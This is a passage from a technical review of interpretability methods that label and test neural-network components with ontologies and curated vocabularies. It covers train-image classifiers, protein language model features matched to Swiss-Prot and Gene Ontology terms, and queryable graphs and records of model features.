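The vocabulary in the last column included concepts for long wagons and passenger cars but not for reinforced cars or empty trains. The best theory of type A then counted every train as type A, which is right half the time. Low fidelity can therefore indicate that the vocabulary lacks something the network's answers depend on.

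The theory of type A in terms of wagons looks quite different from the ontology's definition:

TypeA ≡ (∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)

If a train has a passenger car, the first bracket is true, and the second is true only if the train also has a reinforced car. If it has no passenger car, the second bracket is true, and the first is true only if the train has no freight wagon either, so its wagons are empty. These two cases are exactly the two kinds of type A train. The search recovered the rule without the terms "war train" or "empty train", but a reader would have to work through the brackets to see that.

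High fidelity has the same weakness as a correct justification. A network with 99% accuracy agrees with the true rule about 99% of the time, so a theory that matches the rule will score well whatever the network does internally. Fidelity also correlates with the accuracy of the mapping networks (0.82), so it is partly a measure of how accurate those networks are.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore designed a test in which networks could reach the same answers in different ways. They added four traffic signals to the train images, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to detect whether any signal was on. Whenever a top signal was on, so was a bottom one, and vice versa, so a network could succeed by looking at only the top pair or only the bottom pair.

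When the researchers gave DL-Learner the true labels of the images, it always returned the same theory, "bottom left or bottom right". When they gave it the mapping networks' readings, it returned that theory for 42% of the networks, "top left or top right" for 22%, and some other combination for 36%. Since all 50 networks saw the same kind of images, these differences are the group's best evidence that mapping networks reflect what an individual network has learned. They don't prove that the "top" networks ignore the bottom signals. One could test this by switching off only the top signals in an image and checking whether the network's answer changes.

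Fulde doubts that the method will transfer to real images, where concepts are harder to separate and probes are less accurate. Fulde also criticises the lack of a strategy for choosing which activations a mapping network should read. Input Reduce was an earlier attempt at such a strategy, and *Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) later proposed a way to choose a suitable layer automatically.

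### Changing activations to add or remove a concept

In their later work, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledged that the induced theories mostly capture correlations between concepts and outputs. They turned to interventions on the activations themselves, first in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023). In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, published a fuller version. To make a network respond as if an image contained a concept, they follow three steps:

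1. Run 200 images with the concept and 200 without it through the network, and compare each neuron's activations on the two sets.
2. Select the neurons whose activations separate the two sets well.
3. On a new image, replace the activation of each selected neuron with its median over the images that contain the concept. To remove the concept, use the median over the images without it.

They score the separation in step 2 by how little the two distributions of activations overlap:

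r = 1 − ∫ min(f₊(a), f₋(a)) da

Here f₊ and f₋ are the estimated densities of the neuron's activation a with and without the concept. r is 1 if the densities do not overlap and 0 if they are identical. The researchers choose a cut-off for r for each concept by testing which set of neurons changes the output as expected on held-out images.

The ontology now has a new role, which is to predict the effect of an intervention. A train with a passenger car but no reinforced car is not type A unless it is empty, which it can't be. If the intervention adds a reinforced car, the axiom for WarTrain makes it type A, so network A's answer should change from no to yes. In other cases, the ontology predicts that the answer should stay the same. The table gives the share of test images on which network A's output matched the prediction:

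| Concept | Neurons changed | Added, answer should change | Added, answer should stay | Removed, answer should change | Removed, answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 92.8% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| War train | 11 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

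Changing only 11 to 21 of Network A's about two million neurons reliably has these effects. Here the researchers changed the main network's activations and measured that network's output, unlike in the tests of the mapping networks.

The results for empty trains and war trains are less impressive than they look because either concept is sufficient for type A. Adding one should always produce a yes, so neurons that only push the output towards yes would pass the test. Reinforced cars are a better test because adding one should matter only if the train also has a passenger car. The 99.0% for images where the answer should stay the same is encouraging, but that set may include many trains that were already type A.

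De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also combined interventions with mapping networks to test whether network A had learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, a relation in the ontology. They added "empty train" to 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars, and in 95.6% of them the mapping network stopped detecting a passenger car. They then added "has a passenger car" to 1,000 images of empty trains, but the mapping network stopped detecting an empty train in only 2%. They conclude that the network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that trains with passenger cars are not empty.

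These statements are logically equivalent, so an ontology that contains one entails the other, and no axiom can describe the asymmetry the researchers found. A network computes from input to output, so changing some neurons can affect only later ones. The neurons for more abstract concepts tended to lie in later layers, so their position may explain part of the asymmetry. Some neurons selected for "empty train" may also respond to passenger cars, since images of empty trains never contain any. Setting those neurons to their "empty" values would then directly remove the evidence for a passenger car. The experiment shows that the two interventions have different effects, but it does not establish that the network has partly learned an axiom.

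The researchers also tried the method on photographs of German traffic signs. They trained a network to distinguish four classes of signs, then added or removed the concepts "has a black symbol" and "has a black band". The output matched their expectations in 91.4% to 100% of cases, although the black symbol required changes to 148 neurons, perhaps because the signs carry many different symbols.

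On ImageNet, they tested MobileNetV2, a ready-made classifier, with pictures of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog. Covering the dogs' faces reduced accuracy from 70% to 36%. Adding the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" by changing 109 neurons then raised it to 64%. This would be more convincing if they had also changed those neurons while the network processed pictures of other dogs. If the network then classified those dogs as ridgebacks, the neurons might represent the whole breed rather than its face.

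One can also use a probe to decide how to change the activations. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lets a user correct the concept values that a probe reads, and a program then edits a whole layer of activations to match. In one example, a network classified a picture of a bear as an otter, and correcting several concepts changed its prediction to a bear. Changing the activations to give the desired probe reading does not always have the desired effect on the network's output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared their medians with new activations calculated from a probe. With the neurons chosen by overlap, the medians produced the expected output in 98.0% of cases and the probe-based values in 89.7%.

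### RevelioNN and the cost of labels

Agafonov and Ponomarev's *RevelioNN* presents an open-source library that implements mapping networks. It works with convolutional networks that are written in the PyTorch framework and answer a yes-or-no question. Users supply the trained network, an OWL ontology and images labelled with the ontology's concepts.

The library offers three ways to find the concepts. An exhaustive search trains a separate mapping network for every combination of layer and concept, which shows where each concept is easiest to read but takes a long time. A heuristic search skips some combinations and may miss the best layer. The third option trains one larger mapping network that takes all the chosen layers as input and has a separate output for each concept. Because this network learns the concepts together, its training can also use logical relations between them.

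RevelioNN also passes the mapping networks' probabilities to the reasoner, whereas the Lisbon system turns each one into a plain yes or no. Its reasoner, BUNDLE, attaches a probability to each statement and uses these to rank the justifications. In the paper's example, the image contains a star and an ellipse, and the ontology includes these axioms:

- ∃has.Ellipse ⊓ ∃has.Star ⊑ EllStar
- EllStar ⊑ C1

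The second follows from the ontology's definition of the target class C1. If the mapping networks gave the star a probability of 0.9 and the ellipse 0.8, and the axioms were certain, this justification would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This assumes the two readings are independent, which is doubtful when both come from the same activations. Still, a ranking gives users a reason to trust one justification more than another, which would have helped with network A's mixtures of correct and incorrect justifications.

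Agafonov and Ponomarev also show an example with real photographs, in which a network detects pizzas with meat or vegetables. The library found the concept "pepperoni" and highlighted the right part of the picture. They present such examples but don't measure how often the explanations are correct. According to GitHub, the code was last updated on 30 April 2024.

All these systems need images labelled with the concepts in the ontology. A few hundred images per concept were enough for the drawn trains, whose labels came with the data set. For real images, people usually have to supply the labels, and Sharkey and colleagues note that labelling even a single concept can take substantial effort. Fulde considers the labelling hopeless for large models that recognise thousands of concepts, unless some of it can be automated. He expects the method to suit narrow fields such as particular medical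 diagnoses.

In *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, a master's thesis from the same university, Patronilo (2025) tries to avoid concept labels altogether. The method trains a new network in two parts. The first identifies concepts in the image, and the second works out the answer from those concepts alone. Justifications therefore use the same concepts the network uses to compute its answer, which removes the main objection to probes. But without labels, something else has to ensure that the part of the network called "freight wagon" really responds to freight wagons. The method also cannot explain an already trained network.

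## Labelling protein-model features with the Gene Ontology and Swiss-Prot

These methods are costly to apply to photographs because someone must label the images, but biologists have already done much of the labelling for proteins. Curators read the experimental literature and record, in fixed vocabularies, what a protein does and which parts of it are responsible. Researchers can label the components of a protein model by comparing them with these records, without drawing masks or paying annotators.

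### Protein models and their vocabularies

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. Protein language models are transformers trained on these chains. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes how ESM-2, a widely studied family of these models, learns. Training hides about 15% of a protein's residues, and the model learns to predict them from the others. The smallest version described has 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 activations per residue, and the largest version has 15 billion parameters. Training includes no information about which residues bind zinc or cut up other proteins. If a component picks out such residues, it presumably formed because it helps predict the sequence.

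Swiss-Prot is the manually curated part of UniProt, a large protein database (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*). Many of its annotations apply to particular residues. They mark active sites, where a chemical reaction takes place, as well as short characteristic patterns called motifs and larger units called domains.

The Gene Ontology describes proteins at a more general level. Its three branches cover molecular functions, biological processes and the parts of a cell where proteins are found. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, worked with 6,851, 21,356 and 2,829 terms from these branches. Axioms connect the terms through subclass links and relations such as "part of" and "regulates". One chain of subclass links, which appears in *RumiFold* by Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), concerns enzymes that use a metal to cut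 proteins:

metalloendopeptidase activity ⊑ endopeptidase activity ⊑ peptidase activity ⊑ hydrolase activity ⊑ catalytic activity

A protein with the first term therefore also has the other four. This rule follows from the subclass axioms, so a curator only needs to record the most specific term. But a program has to add the ancestors before comparing terms with features. Otherwise, if a feature responds to all peptidases, its response would look like an error on every protein annotated only with a narrower term.

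### Matching a feature to a concept

Most of the protein studies use a matching procedure from *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024). Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2, turning the 320 activations of each residue into 10,240 features per layer. They then matched features to concepts as follows:

1. Take 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and record, for each residue, which of 433 concepts it carries. Keep half the proteins for a final test.
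2. Divide each feature's activations by their maximum, so that they range from 0 to 1.
3. Choose a threshold (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8) and count the feature as active on residues above it.
4. Calculate precision, the share of active residues that carry the concept.
5. Calculate recall, the share of the concept's annotated domains in which the feature is active on at least one correct residue.
6. Combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and keep the threshold with the highest F1.
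7. Accept the match if F1 is above 0.5 both on the first half of the proteins and on the test half.

Suppose that a collection has 20 annotated kinase domains, and that one feature behaves like this:

| Threshold | Active residues | Of these, in a kinase domain | Domains with an active residue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 18 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
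| 0.8 | 30 | 27 | 12 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The higher threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses more domains, so the procedure keeps 0.5.

A feature's score depends heavily on whether recall is counted per residue or per domain. One InterPLM feature is active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. Its precision is 1.0, but its recall per residue is 0.011, so its F1 is 0.02. When recall is counted per domain, both recall and F1 are 1.0.

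Simon and Zou made this change to avoid penalising features for being more specific than the annotations, but it also removes the penalty for a label that covers too much. That penalty was the main advantage of intersection over union in the example of pets and animals. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" correctly identifies the proteins in which this feature is active, but it omits the two particular positions that the feature picks out.

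### How many features and concepts match

Simon and Zou report up to 2,548 matched features per layer, compared with at most 46 matched neurons. These counts exaggerate the advantage of features, because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. The 46 neurons are 14% of a layer's neurons, while 2,548 features would be 25% of its features. Simon and Zou also say that fewer than 20% of features get a Swiss-Prot label, so the 2,548 may count pairs of features and concepts rather than distinct features.

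The range of concepts is better evidence, with the features matching 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. Features from autoencoders trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none, although hundreds of them each still responded to a single type of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what the model has learned.

Parsan and colleagues applied the same score to a larger model, the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 that supplies the representations for ESMFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They used 476 concepts and dictionaries of 20,480 features. The ranges below cover two types of autoencoder:

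| Kind of concept | Number tested | Matched, 3-billion model | Matched, 8-million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193–195 | 50–72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19–20 | 10–13 |
| Motifs | 37 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Targeting peptides | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All concepts, including other kinds | 476 | 233 | 72–95 |

The larger model clearly does better. The scoring may partly explain its success with domains, since one active residue is enough to find a domain of any length, while a motif has only a few residues on which a feature can activate. The totals also depend on the autoencoder and the layers examined. Simon and Zou, for example, matched 143 concepts in the same small model, using a slightly shorter list.

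Lu and colleagues built RumiFold by training a general-purpose language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what proteins do. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the stored values that the model reads when it answers. Their vocabulary had 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, including Gene Ontology terms.

A feature was labelled with a concept only if it predicted that concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. 13.7% of the features met this criterion, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain and are active on only a few residues of each member. About 1% of features respond to a particular kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96) or the cysteines that form disulfide bonds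 (F1 0.75).

The share of labelled features was higher, at 21.3%, for the output of the protein encoder that feeds RumiFold. But RumiFold's own features covered more functional sites. After training on the Gene Ontology, 19 of 69 active-site concepts had a dedicated feature, compared with 7 in the encoder's output. One dictionary can therefore have a larger share of labelled features than another but a smaller share of concepts with a feature.

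Lu and colleagues did not test whether removing or adding any of these features changed the model's answers, but they did intervene on directions for Gene Ontology terms. They found each direction by subtracting the average stored values of proteins without the term from those of proteins with it. Adding the direction for RNA binding made the model write that function for 76% of proteins that lacked it, but adding the one for ATP binding worked for only 9%. The edits also disturbed other answers. The model kept only 14% to 57% of the terms it had written before, depending on the function, compared with 84% to 89% after a random edit of the same size.

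Simon and Zou intervened on features, but only in a few short sequences. Three features respond to glycine, an amino acid, where it occurs at every third position, as in collagen. Increasing the activation of these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers increased their activation. This is good evidence that the repeating pattern affects the model's predictions, but the researchers wrote the description "periodic glycine" themselves, so the experiment doesn't test any of the Swiss-Prot labels.

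### Building the Gene Ontology into an autoencoder

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may mix several concepts in one feature, and its designer discovers this only when trying to label it. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the labels before training. ProtSAE reserves one feature for each Gene Ontology term and leaves the others free. It minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_reconstruction + L_annotation + L_axiom

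The first trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations. The second trains a linear probe for each term on annotated proteins, and the feature reserved for that term uses the probe's direction. The third uses Gene Ontology axioms in four forms that the description logic EL allows: C ⊑ D, C ⊓ D ⊑ E, C ⊑ ∃R.D and ∃R.C ⊑ D.

To turn axioms into numbers, the method treats each term as a ball in the activation space. The probe's weights w give the centre, and its offset b gives the radius. For C ⊑ D, the ball for C should lie inside the ball for D. Ignoring a small margin, the penalty for breaking this rule is

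max(0, ‖w_C − w_D‖ + b_C − b_D)

If C has radius 2, D has radius 4 and their centres are 1 apart, the penalty is max(0, 1 + 2 − 4) = 0, because C fits inside D. If the centres are 3 apart, part of C lies outside D and the penalty is 1.

The features can violate the ancestor rule even when the penalty is zero. The probe's score for D minus its score for C is (w_D − w_C) · x + b_D − b_C, where x is the activation vector after subtracting an offset. When C lies inside D, this difference is at least (b_D − b_C)(1 − ‖x‖). It cannot be negative if x has length 1 or less, but for longer vectors a protein can score higher for "metalloendopeptidase activity" than for its ancestor "peptidase activity". Counting how often this happens on new proteins would test the rule directly.

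ProtSAE predicted protein functions much better than ordinary autoencoders, with an AUC of 0.797 compared with 0.565 for the best of them. AUC is roughly the chance that a protein with a given term scores higher than one without it. Linear probes on the model's activations reached 0.751 and did slightly better than ProtSAE on another measure. The similarity is unsurprising, since ProtSAE's reserved features are built from probes. Removing the axiom loss clearly lowered both the AUC and the quality of reconstruction, which suggests that the axioms help in a way the annotations alone do not.

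Liu and colleagues also activated the features for seven terms while the model filled in half-hidden proteins. The predicted shapes of the completed proteins were closer to those of natural proteins annotated with those terms than were the predicted shapes of proteins completed without the intervention. Similar shape doesn't guarantee the same function, so only a laboratory test could show whether the new proteins work as intended.

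### Features described by language models or by shape

Some groups label features without a curated vocabulary. For InterPLM, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet records of proteins that activated each feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature's pattern. The records included Gene Ontology terms, which InterPLM uses only in this step. Claude then used its descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the features. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

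A newer dictionary for ESMC, a 6-billion-parameter protein model, describes each of its 16,384 features. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions and sorted them into 14 categories. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254).

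Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign bacterial and archaeal enzymes to 161 classes based only on which 64 features were most active in each protein. It classified 78.9% of the test enzymes correctly, close to the 80.5% achieved by BLASTp, a standard program that searches for similar known sequences. The features evidently carry information about enzyme function, but the classifier doesn't use their descriptions, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the descriptions are correct. Free-text descriptions are also harder to use than ontology terms, because two descriptions may express the same idea in different words, and no subclass link connects "catalytic triad geometry" to hydrolases.

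Setlur and colleagues describe features by the shape of the protein where they are active. For each residue, they calculate 44 properties of a stretch of 21 residues, such as how sharply the chain bends and how many residues from distant parts of the chain lie close by. A classifier for each feature then predicts from these properties where the feature is active. In layer 4 of the smallest ESM-2, the predictions were better than chance for 92.8% of features, compared with 61.5% for labels from InterPro, a database that combines several protein vocabularies.

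As with the crop classifiers, a statistically significant result can be very weak. Setlur and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets about 0.01 and perfect prediction gets 1. On held-out proteins, 82% of the layer 4 features with a geometric label scored below 0.3, and 6% scored above 0.6.

Shape is more useful for telling apart features that share a label. Four features had the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each was active on a different part of the domain, and the classifiers predicted all four well. Setlur and colleagues also removed 200 features, one at a time, from the model's activations. For a significant proportion, this changed the model's predictions of which residues touch. The predictions changed in the geometric property most closely tied to the feature, and by more than they did after removing comparable features. This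 supports a causal role for some geometric labels. Most of the shapes were predictions from AlphaFold, but a small check used structures determined by experiment.

### Missing annotations and unlabelled features

The matching procedure counts a residue without an annotation as a negative example, although the annotation may simply be missing. Simon and Zou found a feature that responds to the Nudix box, a motif in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had this annotation in Swiss-Prot. The remaining protein looked very similar at the same position, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for it, so the procedure had counted a correct detection as a false positive.

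Annotation gaps can hide a feature's failures as well as its successes, so Lu and colleagues are not necessarily right to conclude that their scores are lower bounds. Take the kinase feature from the earlier example, with an F1 of 0.82. If the 15 apparent false alarms lie in five real but unannotated kinase domains, its precision is really 1.0 and its recall 23/25, which raises F1 to 0.96. But if there are also 20 unannotated domains in which the feature is inactive, recall falls to 23/45 and F1 to 0.68, lower than the original score. This case is realistic, because unusual domains may well be harder for both curators and models to recognise.

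The features can help biologists find gaps in the database. If a reliable feature is active in a protein that lacks the corresponding annotation, the annotation may be missing, and curators can check. This use treats the feature's label as a reading of the input protein, and the curators' check protects against false alarms.

The second weakness is that most features have no label, partly because the vocabularies are small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short motifs in organisms such as animals and plants had only about 350 entries in 2025. One InterPLM feature responds to a spiral structure, the hexapeptide beta helix, that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Unlabelled features are probably not mostly meaningless, because the quality of Claude's descriptions barely correlated (0.11) with how well a feature matched a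 Swiss-Prot concept. If most were meaningless, their descriptions should have been much worse than those of labelled features.

Experts can fill some of the gaps, but this takes time. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of what makes small antibodies stable in heat, relied heavily on experts to work out what features meant. Parsan and colleagues also point to evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, in which case a new label for feature 7653 of one is of no use for the other.

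### Names without inference

None of these studies uses a reasoner to derive conclusions from its labels. Simon and Zou, and Parsan and colleagues, treat each Swiss-Prot concept as a separate yes-or-no question about a residue, and Lu and colleagues do the same with Gene Ontology terms for whole proteins. All three studies use their vocabularies as lists of names. Liu and colleagues use the Gene Ontology's axioms to shape the features during training, but they do not run a reasoner afterwards.

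This affects which labels the features receive. InterPLM has a group of three features labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", after a tube-shaped structure through which bacteria take in nutrients. One responds almost exclusively to this structure (F1 0.998). The other two respond to beta barrels in general but receive the same label, with lower F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. If an ontology listed the different kinds of beta barrel as subclasses of one class, a program could combine their annotated residues and test the general label, as Massidda and Bacciu did for "animal" in photographs.

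A reasoner could also detect contradictions. In one of RumiFold's written answers, the model described a protein's catalytic site as a single residue, an aspartate, and then called the protein a serine-type endopeptidase. These enzymes depend on a serine, and the protein was in fact an aspartic peptidase. Lu and colleagues noticed the conflict by reading the answer. A program could have found it with two axioms:

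- SerineEndopeptidase ⊑ ∃hasCatalyticResidue.Serine
- Serine ⊑ ¬Aspartate

The program would also need the model's description written as an assertion that *all* the catalytic residues are aspartates. Otherwise, under the open-world assumption, the protein could also have a catalytic serine that the description leaves out. The same check would work on concepts read from features, but an inactive serine feature would not rule out a catalytic serine.

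## Turning a model's components into a graph or records that can be queried

Lists of labelled features, like those the protein studies produced, do not show how the features relate to one another, and anyone looking for features that concern breathing has to search by hand. In 2026 two groups tried to organise components so that people could query them. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve arranged a language model's features as a graph in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues gave each component a structured record in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

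### Choosing the features for a biology graph

Winnicki and colleagues took their features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They used layers 20 and 21, which have about 65,000 features each. Many such features respond to punctuation, formatting or stock phrases, and would clutter a map of biology. To remove them, the researchers compared each feature's activations on an introductory biology textbook with those on textbooks of modern world history and physical geology. A feature that is as active on the geology book as on the biology book probably has little to do with biology.

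The filter has two stages. First, a program measures how often a feature is active in the biology book, how much more active it is there than in the other two books, and how concentrated its activity is in particular chapters or subchapters. It keeps the 30,000 features with the best combined score. It then gathers evidence on each one, including a description, example sentences from all three books and the titles of the chapters where it is active. An automated judge, apparently a language model, uses this evidence to decide whether the sentences show the described concept, whether the concept belongs to biology, and whether it fits the biology text better than the other texts. The features that pass become the nodes of the graph. Winnicki and colleagues do not report how many passed.

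### Links between features that occur together

In the first of two graphs, a link means that two features tend to be active in the same sentences. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. If n_a sentences contain feature a, n_b contain feature b and n_ab contain both, the weight of the link is their Jaccard similarity:

J(a, b) = n_ab / (n_a + n_b − n_ab)

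The weight of a link between two features is their intersection over union, the measure Network Dissection uses, with sentences in place of pixels. Suppose a feature for mitochondria is present in 40 sentences, a feature for ATP (the molecule that carries energy in cells) in 60, and both in 20. The weight is 20/(40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. A feature for cells in general, present in 500 sentences, might share 30 of them with the mitochondria feature, for a weight of only 30/(40 + 500 − 30) = 0.06. The formula stops very common features from having strong links to everything. The program keeps only the strongest links of each feature. It can also count paragraphs, subchapters or chapters instead of sentences, and a feature is present in one of these if it is present in any of its sentences.

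One cannot tell from a weight why two features go together. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier graphs of this kind, which a program searched for tightly linked groups. One group corresponds to the programming language C++. Another, from a graph weighted by correlation, mixes the names "Allen" and "Adams".

Winnicki and colleagues therefore added a step that labels each link with a phrase. Their program collects sentences that contain both features and sentences that contain only one. It checks that the shared sentences show both concepts, then proposes a short phrase for the relation, or a cautious default if the evidence is weak. In one case, a feature described as "yellow" was linked to a feature for national parks. The shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link concerned a place name. A program that had only the two descriptions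 could easily have missed this.

### Links through a transcoder

Such links have no direction and do not show how the model gets from one concept to another. For the second graph, Winnicki and colleagues used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains, learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately. Their transcoder has about 16,000 entries, which correspond to an autoencoder's features.

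Each entry k has a read direction r_k and a write direction w_k. It becomes active when the incoming activations lie far enough along r_k, and it then adds a multiple of w_k to them. The entry can connect feature a at layer 20 to feature b at layer 21 if a's direction, d_a, is similar to r_k, and if w_k is similar to e_b, the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect b. At positions in the text where both features are active, the evidence for the connection is

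max(0, d_a · r_k) × t_k × max(0, e_b · w_k)

where t_k is the activation of entry k. If the two similarities are 0.5 and 0.3 and t_k is 4, the evidence is 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The weight of the link from a to b is the sum of this evidence over all entries and all positions in the chosen sentence. The program labels these links much as it labels the others, using the sentences with the strongest evidence.

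The formula ignores entries that suppress b, and it counts a faintly active a as much as a strongly active one. It also leaves out attention, because Gemma Scope's transcoders cover only the MLP. Winnicki and colleagues name attention as something to add. Each part of a transformer layer also adds its output to the activations it receives, so b may be active at layer 21 largely because the same information was already there at layer 20. A link therefore shows that a suitable pathway was active, but b might be just as strong without a. The researchers call their links "not a literal claim of unique causal structure".

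### How well the graph follows the textbook

To evaluate the first graph, Winnicki and colleagues checked whether it reflects the chapters of the biology book. They assigned each feature to the chapter where it is most prominent and compared these assignments with the graph's groups and links.

| Unit used to count co-occurrence | Alignment with chapters | Alignment with subchapters | Link weight within one chapter | Distance within chapters, relative to distance between them |
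|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2.005 | 0.849 | 87.0% | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 2.190 | 0.836 | 81.1% | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 1.109 | 0.226 | 57.5% | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.995 | 0.247 | 23.0% | 0.983 |

The alignment scores are not capped at 1, so they are useful mainly for comparing rows. Counting co-occurrence within sentences or paragraphs works best. Whole chapters work badly because two features that each appear once, at opposite ends of a long chapter, count as occurring together.

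The 87% is less impressive than it looks, because the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters and subchapters. Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that chapter labels did not guide the layout or the grouping. A more basic problem is that related words already appear together in the textbook. "Lung" and "trachea", for example, are mostly in the chapter on breathing, so a graph that linked the book's own words with the same formula would probably also recover its chapters. The study does not include this comparison, so it shows that the features follow the topics of the text, but not how the model organises biology. It also has no graph of unfiltered features, which would have shown how much the filter helps.

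Winnicki and colleagues did not measure how often the phrases on the links are right. They also did not change any activations, though this would be an easy way to test the transcoder links. If a supports b, reducing a at layer 20 should weaken b at layer 21. The next section describes a graph whose links come from edits to the input. Winnicki and colleagues eventually want to compare a model's internal concepts with its written reasoning, and they present the graph only as a first step.

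### A record with typed fields

Chouman and colleagues observed that interpretability results tend to stay in the notebooks and scripts of the study that produced them. They address this with a standard record, which they call a Manifestation Unit. A program fills in its fields from a model's activations and a labelled data set. The example below comes from a model that generates pictures of faces.

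| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | the component's name | dimension 63 |
| Concepts | a ranked list, with strengths | wearing lipstick, correlation 0.303 |
| Relations | components with correlated activations | dimensions 320, 241 and 310 |
| Statistics | measurements of the component | variance 0.0174; 368 strong correlations |
| Intervention settings | how to change the component | adjust it together with correlated dimensions |
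| Attention | for transformers, where an attention head looks | none |

A correlation of 0.303 is weak, since it means dimension 63 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the lipstick label. The dimension also correlates strongly with 368 of the other 511 dimensions, so "wearing lipstick" is a poor name for it. The record includes these correlations, which a list of names would leave out.

Chouman and colleagues made records for the 512 dimensions of the face model, the 224 filters of a small convolutional network, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The convolutional network sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into six classes of animals and four of vehicles, and these ten classes are the only possible concepts for its filters. Each filter's record ranks the classes by strength. Filter 81, for example, has a strength of 0.92 for dogs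 and 0.31 for cats. The published formula for a filter's selectivity gives the same number for every class, so the program must have used another calculation to rank them, presumably one based on the filter's average activation for each class.

### Finding the right record

People query the records with ordinary English questions, such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" or "Which dimensions relate to smiling?" If a question names a component, the program fetches its record directly. It also runs a semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Chouman and colleagues tested this with 50 questions for each of the two image models and measured precision, the share of the first five results that were relevant.

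| Method | Face model | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Lookup by name only | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| Full system without lookup by name | 4.8% | 26.0% |
| Baseline: keyword and semantic search over the same data | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| The same data written as continuous prose | 3.7% | 2.8% |

They conclude that the typed structure matters, since the baseline had the same content. But most of the advantage comes from looking up names. Name lookup alone beats the baseline by more than 40 points for both models. Without it, the full system does worse than the baseline on the face model and only slightly better on the convolutional network. Name lookup does use some structure, a separate field for a component's name, but any ordinary database has such a field.

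The correct answers to the test questions also came from the records. For "Which dimensions relate to smiling?", they were all the records that listed smiling among their main concepts. The precision of 96.8% therefore shows that the search finds what the records contain, and it would be the same if the record for a filter were wrong about the network.

### Amplifying and zeroing filters

Chouman and colleagues tested the records by intervening on the convolutional network. To make the network classify a picture as a dog, for example, they retrieved eight filters with "dog" as their strongest class and multiplied their activations by 30, 50 or 70. They counted an attempt as successful if the prediction changed to "dog" and the probability of "dog" rose by more than 0.1. They tried all 90 combinations of an original and a target class at each of the three strengths, for 270 attempts in total.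 In a second test, they took 100 correctly classified pictures from each class, set the eight filters for that class to zero, and measured how many pictures the network still classified correctly.

| Filters chosen | Predictions changed by amplifying | Accuracy lost by zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Target is the filter's strongest class | 76.3% | 38.3 points |
| Most selective for the target, whatever the strongest class | 58.9% | not reported |
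| Random | 6.7% | 3.6 points |

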